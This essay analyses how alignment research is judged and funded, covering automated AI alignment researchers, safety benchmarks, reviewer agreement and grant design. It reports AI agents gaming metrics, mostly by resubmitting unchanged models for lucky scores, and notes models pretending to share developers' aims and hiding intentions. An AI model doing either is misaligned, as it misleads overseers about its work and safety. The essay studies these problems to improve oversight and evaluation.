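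*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that real models have already misbehaved, for instance by pretending to share their developers' aims. But it calls these cases "the easy version" because people could readily verify that the models were misaligned. In the hard version, people can't recognise the model's bad behaviour. An experimenter needs some way to tell success from failure, so a demand for experiments on present models selects the easy cases, even with fairer or better-informed referees.

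Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many tasks that would reduce the risk from advanced AI get no practical feedback from experiments, so people have to rely on the kind of argument found in philosophy. A field that published only what it could test by experiment would have to leave those tasks to others.

The opposing view treats the lack of feedback on some work as a reason for caution. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and assemble the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. They argue that this could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The danger is greatest where the work is hard to supervise, because flawed human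 judgement lets mistakes through.

Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do research and don't defend any journal's rules, but their reasoning also applies to people. If a human author makes a mistake in an argument about superintelligence, there may never be a result that exposes it, and other authors may build on it for years. Someone who worries about this will see a demand for experiments as a gain, even if the field gives up some interesting questions.

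There is also a more hopeful argument for starting with experiments. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that AI agents doing empirical work could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate other research, including ways to detect an AI that hides its intentions. If that works, a field that begins with measurable questions is only postponing the hard ones. Blanchard thought something similar had happened in economics.

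But Bowkis and colleagues' argument also counts against the experimental side, because the plan they criticise uses empirical evidence. Much depends on whether results from current models hold for later ones, which researchers can at least check one generation at a time. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* reports that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for models as capable as GPT-5.5. It also criticises the field for never rerunning some important experiments on the newest models. The Alignment Journal has no plans yet to publish replications. Even a result that holds for one new release could fail for a system far beyond human ability.

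Some researchers replace a question about the future with one they can test now. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. A perfect method would make the strong model as good as one trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap to that ideal after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. This is a reasonable substitute, much like testing payments to Ugandan landowners for keeping their trees when nobody can randomise a tax. How far the result applies to the original question depends on whether a weak model makes the same sorts of mistakes as a human supervisor, which the score doesn't measure.

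### Safety scores that followed capability

An experimental standard depends on sound measurements, and in 2024 researchers found early evidence that some of alignment's were flawed. They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability. Some safety scores rose as models became more capable, others improved mainly when developers tuned a model for conversation, and a third group didn't improve with scale. Scores in the first group are a poor basis for rewarding safety research. If a truthfulness test consists of factual questions, for example, a larger model will score higher because it has learned more facts, and its developer can report progress on safety even if it did no safety research.

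Such benchmarks could also misdirect researchers by drawing them to problems that would have gone away anyway. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, have since reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and documented technical and conceptual weaknesses. Among other things, they want researchers to map what can and can't be measured. That map would also help us study how standards redirect research, because it would show which subjects an experimental standard excludes.

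More recent experiments can avoid the 2024 problem by starting from one small model, training it briefly and testing it again. A higher safety score then can't come from using a bigger model, but researchers have to guard against training that makes the model safer by making it useless.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took both precautions. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. They then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

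The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which punishes a method that neglects any one benchmark. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

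(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

or 40%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved at all. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, the model trained with their best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

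Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compares the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The humans worked on seven of the failures, and each spent up to eight hours on a method for one of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%.

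The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150, so luck somewhat inflates the agents' results. A second comparison is harder to dismiss. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea and could improve on it, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so on these problems an experienced researcher's suggestion of where to begin helped very little.

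The costs matter more than who won in choosing which questions to study. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the computer time for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on a single idea cost $1,200.

The agents didn't explore widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on published work. On power seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the agents produced them and scored at least as well. But in the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Agents left to themselves may therefore narrow the range of alignment methods, as benchmarks did in machine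 learning generally, though a simple instruction can partly counteract this.

People can also miss problems in work that is scored. A monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), though it may have missed other cases. In most of the flagged cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes another group's run, in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. Such errors are easier to find when work is measurable, provided somebody reads the logs.

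### Choosing which project to run

The agents in that study were given their questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which safety projects are worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final set contained 92 pairs of proposals, each with a confident preference and scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

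Even 60% may overstate what the models can do. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would get at least 55 right (60%) about 4% of the time. If 20 models were all guessing independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one did that well. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance, though with so few pairs the test is a poor guide to which model is best.

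Before the experts discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, not much better than chance. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues removed the close calls. The proposals all came from one model, so many pairs may have been about equally good. Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and others because researchers expected different techniques to work. Even so, one referee's opinion of a proposal, formed without discussion, seems to be a poor predictor of the next referee's. If reviewers can judge a project's promise only this roughly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that authors will work on benchmark gains instead.

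TASTE also can't show that the experts were right, because its labels record which proposals they preferred, not which would have taught anyone more. One reader who commented on *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The reader doubted that either had done enough to form a considered opinion.

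Models do much better once someone has chosen the question. In *TasteVal*, a separate test with a similar name, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed research problems from AI development and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with less than half the computing, though the margin is uncertain, and at about a thirtieth of the cost. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes the ability to pick interesting problems, but *TasteVal* does not test this.

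Judging arguments may turn out to be easier for models than judging proposals. Cooper and colleagues' index is based mainly on how closely a model's ratings of arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk match those of human experts. The top score in August 2026 was 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores had climbed steadily since late 2024. If scores keep rising, researchers who write conceptual papers could get quick and fairly reliable criticism, which sceptics say such work lacks. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, and colleagues gave second opinions on only some of them, so a high score partly means agreeing with her.

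### What becomes cheap, and what stays expensive

These experiments suggest that a question will take little work to answer if people have already turned it into several good tests and each attempt takes minutes. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. People first had to choose which failures to fix and validate the benchmarks, and that may soon take more work than finding the fix. The Alignment Journal declines benchmark papers, so for now this work would have to appear elsewhere.

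Questions that take few resources to study can still be important. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The trial covered only the same ten failures, but a company would want to know whether a less capable model can improve the alignment of a more capable one.

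Agents that answer well-specified questions with little human effort could influence what human researchers study in opposite ways. Wen and colleagues describe a field with more promising directions than people to pursue them, where working on a well-specified problem takes time from other work. Agents could take over such problems and free people for the rest. But a researcher who needs publications could also use agents to produce ten measured improvements in the time that one used to take, and at a venue that rewards such papers, that researcher would be more tempted to neglect unmeasured questions.

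Chen and colleagues list the failures their method can't reach, and the list is much like the one critics of experiments fear the field will neglect. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, yet they could be dangerous in a more capable successor. Others may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. An agent can try hundreds of fixes that take half an hour to test but only a few that take a week, so Chen and colleagues worry that progress on these failures will fall behind models' capabilities.

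## What could alignment funders and venues do differently?

Funders and venues partly determine whether anyone works on the slow, unmeasured failures Chen and colleagues describe. Other fields have tried most of the obvious reforms, with mixed results. Before choosing among them, a funder needs some idea of how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. One tests whether a training method makes a current model less sycophantic. It has an 80% chance of producing an answer worth 1, so it is worth 0.8 on average. The other asks whether a model far more capable than its supervisors would hide its aims from them. It has a 20% chance of a correct answer worth 10, a 30% chance of a confident mistake that costs *c*, and a 50% chance of settling nothing. Its average value is

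0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × c = 2 − 0.3c

The projects are equally good when c is 4. If a mistake costs less than that, the funder should choose the hard question.

The funder could also pay for the hard project and have reviewers check it more strictly. Suppose stricter review stops two thirds of the mistakes but also a quarter of the correct answers, because their authors can't support them well enough. The hard project is then worth 1.5 − 0.1c.

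| Cost of a mistake (c) | Hard project, light review | Hard project, strict review | Tractable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Light review is best when c is below 2.5, and strict review is best when c is between 2.5 and 7. Above 7, the tractable project is best. All these numbers are invented, and the result is as sensitive to the value of 10 assigned to the big answer as it is to c. If the big answer were worth only 6, the hard project with light review would break even at a c of about 1.3 instead of 4.

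An argument's c depends on where the argument is used. On a forum where colleagues expect to find holes in it, a mistake wastes some of their time. If a company relies on it to justify releasing a model, a mistake could do serious harm. That is a reason to review work more lightly when it first appears and most strictly when somebody is about to act on it.

A venue can also lower c, the harm from a mistake, without rejecting any papers. At c = 6, the hard project with light review is worth only 0.2, but if a note about the paper's weak points halved c, the project would be worth 1.1. The guides that the Alignment Journal plans to print beside its papers could do this if people read them.

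### What alignment funders ask for

The published criteria tend to favour projects like the first one. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend about $40 million across 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, mostly experiments on language models. It set a "high bar" for three others, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants to choose other areas if they could.

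Open Philanthropy didn't consider these subjects unimportant. It wrote in the same call that methods able to cope with superhuman systems seem to require fundamental research, and that its list favours areas its evaluators know and isn't a ranking by importance. A high bar makes sense if weak proposals in these areas are common and hard to recognise, since it would reduce the 30% chance of a confident mistake in the example above. But it also gives a good applicant with one idea in these areas and another elsewhere a reason to submit the second.

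According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the UK's Alignment Project judged first-stage applications on whether they were relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Applicants were invited to explain why their problem was important, but importance wasn't one of the five criteria. They also needed clear objectives and expected outcomes, and the fund normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their milestones. A theorist who might spend a year finding out that her question was badly posed would struggle to write those milestones. Shortlisted applicants did get four weeks of help from an assigned expert, which may have saved some rough ideas from rejection.

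Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered up to $5 million per project in 2026 for research on trustworthy AI. The weaknesses listed in its selection criteria, as reposted by the grants site Granted AI, include vague methods such as "we will explore…", benchmarks without a credible argument that they are valid, and no explanation of what people would learn if the project failed. Requiring that explanation is good for risky work, because applicants get credit for a project that would be useful even if it failed.

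Some support can only be used for experiments. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models, which is of little use to someone writing an argument. Other funders have too few people to judge proposals. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also makes grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it funds only researchers nominated by experts because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals.

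Panels don't always follow their written criteria, and no alignment funder seems to have published its rejected proposals by topic. So the calls for proposals show what an applicant is likely to expect, which affects what she proposes, but not what the panels chose.

### A separate track for conceptual work

A venue or funder could reserve places for conceptual work and give it separate reviewers, so that arguments are judged against other arguments rather than against benchmark scores. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate easily measured work from the rest. The review panel might consist mainly of theorists and philosophers, plus one experimentalist to ask what observation would count against each claim.

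ITCS has given theoretical computer scientists something similar since 2010, though nobody seems to have checked whether it changed what they study. Qualitative political science is a less encouraging example, because the work grew in volume but largely outside the journals that matter most for jobs. A conceptual track in alignment could easily have the same problem, with hiring committees treating it as the place for papers that couldn't get in elsewhere. Good theorists would then avoid it, and its papers would become as weak as the committees had assumed.

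A funder can do more than a journal to prevent this because it can pay salaries. If the conceptual panel can support a person for four or five years, a post funded through it is worth having regardless of what committees think of the papers.

The track would also be expensive to run well. In the TASTE study, experienced researchers judging safety proposals agreed barely more often than chance until they had discussed them in pairs. If judging arguments is similarly hard, a panel that skips discussion to save money will choose almost at random or rely on applicants' reputations.

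### Scoring importance apart from rigour

A single overall score hides how reviewers weighed importance against rigour. If reviewers score the two separately, the editor or funder can see both judgements and decide how to weight them. This reform is easy to adopt, but it can fail without anyone noticing.

If reviewers disagree about importance much more than about rigour, averaging pulls the importance scores towards the middle, and the ranking depends mostly on rigour even if the form gives the two equal weight. Suppose three reviewers agree that one proposal deserves 4 for rigour and another deserves 6. For importance, they give the first proposal 9, 5 and 1, and they all give the second 5. Both proposals average 5 for importance, so the second wins on rigour, even though one reviewer thought the first was the most important she had seen.

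*Choose Your Moments* describes an experiment in which biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects. They preferred to fund the ones that divided reviewers, whereas funding agencies typically rank projects by average score. This preference was strongest among the researchers who knew most about a proposal's subject. It weakened when the budget was tight but didn't disappear.

An alignment funder could let each reviewer choose one proposal to fund, whatever the others think. This risks favouritism, which is hard to avoid in a field where most experts know each other. Reviewers can also disagree just because a proposal was badly written and each understood it differently, as happened with some of the TASTE proposals. A short discussion before the final choice would catch some of those cases.

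### Accepting experiments before the results exist

Alignment venues could adopt psychology's Registered Reports. A company or laboratory that had agreed to publish on those terms couldn't easily withhold a disappointing result. But the format changes which experiments are worth proposing, as Gross and Bergstrom showed with a mathematical model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021).

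In the model, a study is valuable if it changes what people believe. The example is an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of people are already certain that there is none, and the other 30% are certain that there is. Learning that you were wrong is worth 1, and learning that you were right is worth 0.

A researcher who is sure there is no life expects the result to surprise 30% of her colleagues, so the finished paper is worth 0.3 to her. One who is sure there is life expects it to surprise the other 70%, and values the paper at 0.7. Now suppose they must first persuade reviewers to approve the experiment. If each reviewer thinks only about what he would learn himself, the experiment is worth nothing, because every reviewer expects to be proved right. If the reviewers instead think about what the whole field would learn, its average value is

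0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The instructions given to reviewers can determine whether anyone settles a dispute. In Gross and Bergstrom's experience, funders often don't say whose beliefs a study should change. The two suspect that reviewers working far from their own speciality then judge a study by what they would personally learn from it, because they don't know where the disagreements are. Letting a panel talk before it judges proposals helps, because the discussion brings out those disagreements.

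Better instructions for reviewers can't help a researcher who disagrees with nearly everyone. Reviewers who judge her plan will predict the result from their own beliefs and conclude that she will probably find nothing, whereas if they saw only finished work, she could run the experiment and publish a result that surprised them. Gross and Bergstrom therefore expect journals and funders to favour cautious proposals when they review work before it is done. Their analysis compares questions of roughly equal importance, so a proposal that seems unlikely to succeed could still win approval if its question is very important.

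Grant records fit the prediction. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, followed 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, such as whether a grant's papers were extreme hits or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. On each measure, the renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 4 to 11 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth. The gap for changing topic was about 7 points. Novel work was renewed more often, so novelty by itself wasn't penalised.

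Some of this caution may be sensible, because a public funder has to justify its failures. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more, which suggests the penalty is larger than it should be. The comparison isn't an experiment. It also covers only scientists who had already won a grant, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think it understates the full penalty.

Accepting a study's plan before the results are known looks most useful to an alignment venue when informed people disagree about the answer and either result would change what they do. One candidate is whether a standard safety method removes a harmful behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. Requiring advance acceptance for every paper would be a mistake, because a researcher who alone doubts the accepted view needs the ordinary route of submitting finished work. Review also takes months, by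 which time a newer model may have replaced the one in the plan. Authors could avoid this problem by fixing the test and the analysis in advance and naming the model on the day they start.

### Standards that rise as a line of work matures

Medical journals exempted the earliest safety trials from their registration rule, and alignment venues could also ask less of early work. The first paper on a new kind of failure might need a clear definition, one good example, and a statement of what evidence would disprove the claim. Once others want to rely on the finding, they would need repeated tests on several models, with the analysis fixed beforehand.

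This matches the standard to c, which is low while a few specialists are debating an idea and rises as others build on it. It also suits new measurements. Researchers could introduce a deception benchmark with an argument that it measures the right thing, and later need evidence that models with better scores deceive people less. Doctors came to trust surrogate endpoints for heart disease in roughly that way.

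Someone has to decide when a line of work has matured, and they may decide too early or too late. Referees who have just struggled to meet the standard for mature work may demand it of a first paper too, as in Ellison's model. Or authors may keep calling their work preliminary for years because that makes it easier to publish. A venue could guard against both by labeling each paper with its stage and stating what event would end that stage, such as a company citing the finding in a safety report.

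Alignment has two further difficulties. First, the later stage depends on people repeating earlier work, and the Alignment Journal doesn't yet plan to publish replications. Second, an idea in medicine usually takes years to reach patients, but an AI company could adopt a new training method within weeks of reading about it. No outsider would have applied the stricter standard by then, so the company would have to apply it itself.

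### Reserving part of the budget

A funder could set aside, say, a fifth of its money for questions nobody can test yet. The NIH does something like this with its targeted calls. In the appendix to his study of those calls, Myers quotes a director of the National Institute of Mental Health, who said his institute used them to fund high-risk science that might suffer in ordinary review and to fund neglected fields.

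Getting scientists to change direction is expensive. Myers estimated in a 2018 version of the study that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change. In an example from his appendix, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving from experiments on language models to the philosophy of agency is surely a much bigger change.

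The change may not last, either. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, noted in its summary of the working paper that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. But Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

A small alignment fund would probably get more for its money by supporting students and newcomers, who have less published work to depart from, than by trying to convert established experimenters.

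Money reserved for risky research can also end up funding safe projects. The NIH has long offered an exploratory grant of up to $275,000 over two years. Yarkoni's *To increase sustainability, NIH should yoke success rates to budgets* reports that in 2013 the National Cancer Institute funded 10.6% of applications for this grant, compared with 14.7% for the standard grant. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) doubt that such a small, short grant encourages risky research. Scientists use it to prepare an application for a standard grant, so they need publishable results quickly. Panels like those that review standard grants will also tend to choose similar projects. Good Science Project's *Science Funders, High-Risk Research, and Apple Pie* (2023) points out that almost any risky proposal has a few critics, which is enough to get it rejected when reviewers look for consensus.

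Longer and more forgiving grants have a better record. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, chooses people instead of projects and funds them for about five years at a time. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed in 1993–95 with NIH-funded winners of prestigious early-career prizes, adjusting for their earlier achievements. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than comparable prize winners, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1%.

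They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is the study's most persuasive result, because a charity that had simply picked the best scientists would not expect more failures. The topics of their papers changed more as well.

HHMI didn't make its appointments at random, and its scientists had generous budgets. Azoulay and colleagues found that these scientists didn't publish more per dollar, and cautioned that a programme for an elite might not work on a larger scale. The scientists' output also took four or five years to exceed that of the comparison group. A funder that expects AI far beyond human ability within three years can't wait that long, so a funder's forecasts about AI should affect how much time it gives grantees to produce results.

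Funders who tolerate failure also risk supporting researchers who don't try. In a discussion of related work, Bergstrom noted that funders can't tell bad luck from lack of effort, so nobody can fully insure researchers against getting no results. HHMI dealt with this by reviewing its scientists leniently at first and more strictly later. About 16% lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost it at the second. Scientists' achievements hardly affected the decision until the second review. They also submitted only their five best papers, which removed the incentive to write many safe ones.

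An alignment fund could copy these rules for its reserved share. It would need to judge the first few years on whether the researcher had seriously tried to clarify the question, and accept a finding that the question was confused as a good outcome.

### Telling authors what reviewers value

Economists badly underestimated how many colleagues would put importance ahead of clean identification. If alignment researchers similarly misjudge their referees, publishing the referees' views could change what people submit and would cost almost nothing. In a talk on his work with Bergstrom, Gross says that the criteria for judging proposals are often subtly ambiguous and that clarifying them can help applicants.

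Open Philanthropy's call is a good model of clarity because applicants could easily see which topics the funder preferred. But clear preferences are also easier to follow, so if those preferences reflect what evaluators happen to know, many applicants will crowd into the same few areas.

What reviewers say they value and what they accept can also differ, so a venue should publish both. If it collects separate scores for importance and rigour, it can calculate how much each one affected its decisions. Suppose an extra point for rigour raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 12 percentage points, and an extra point for importance raises it by 4. The implied weight on importance is then

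4 ÷ (4 + 12) = 25%

That would roughly measure α, the weight in Ellison's model that nobody has yet observed. The estimate would probably be a little too low, because unreliable importance scores predict decisions less well than reviewers' real opinions do. A venue would need several hundred decisions for a stable estimate, so a new journal might have to pool its records with other venues.

Publishing the figure could backfire. Authors would write more inflated introductions if they learned that importance counts, and reviewers who had already decided to reject a paper might lower its importance score to make the decision look consistent. Collecting the scores before reviewers recommend a decision would make the second problem less likely.

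### Testing the criteria

Funders can test which of these changes work. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* suggests that the NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which favours new investigators, and compare the outcomes over time. An alignment funder could compare review criteria in the same way.

In the simplest version, the funder sends the same proposals to two panels with different instructions. This would show whether the criteria change which proposals win, but not whether they change which proposals people write. To learn that, the funder has to randomise before researchers write their proposals. It could tell a random half of the researchers it invites that reviewers will judge feasibility and actionable outputs. It could tell the other half that reviewers will rank proposals by importance and require only that the method give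 some chance of progress. The funder must then judge each proposal by the criteria its author was given, or researchers won't believe its next call.

People who don't know which call an applicant received would read each proposal and record whether researchers could test its question on current models. If 20% of proposals under the ordinary criteria concern questions that nobody can test yet, the funder would need about 300 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. That is a lot for one alignment fund, but several could run the experiment together. Applicants will also tell each other about the calls they received, so it would be better to randomise whole universities or organisations, which requires still more proposals.

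The funder should ask everyone which other project they nearly proposed. This takes little effort and would catch some of the ideas that people drop before writing them up. The funder should also report results for newcomers separately, because a real effect on people who are still choosing a topic could be lost in an average over everybody.

The funder could get a first answer quickly, because the first stage of an application can be short. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words and aimed to reply within two weeks. If both calls drew the same mix of topics, the criteria would be an unlikely cause of any narrowing, and the funder could look instead at salaries or the supply of people trained to do conceptual work.

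If the topics did change, the funder would still need to know whether the change was worthwhile. It could fund some projects from each group and, a few years later, ask people who use alignment research how much they had learned from each project, without telling them which call it came from. It should count confident mistakes as well as successes, and find out whether anyone acted on them. That would begin to replace the invented value of c with a measured one.
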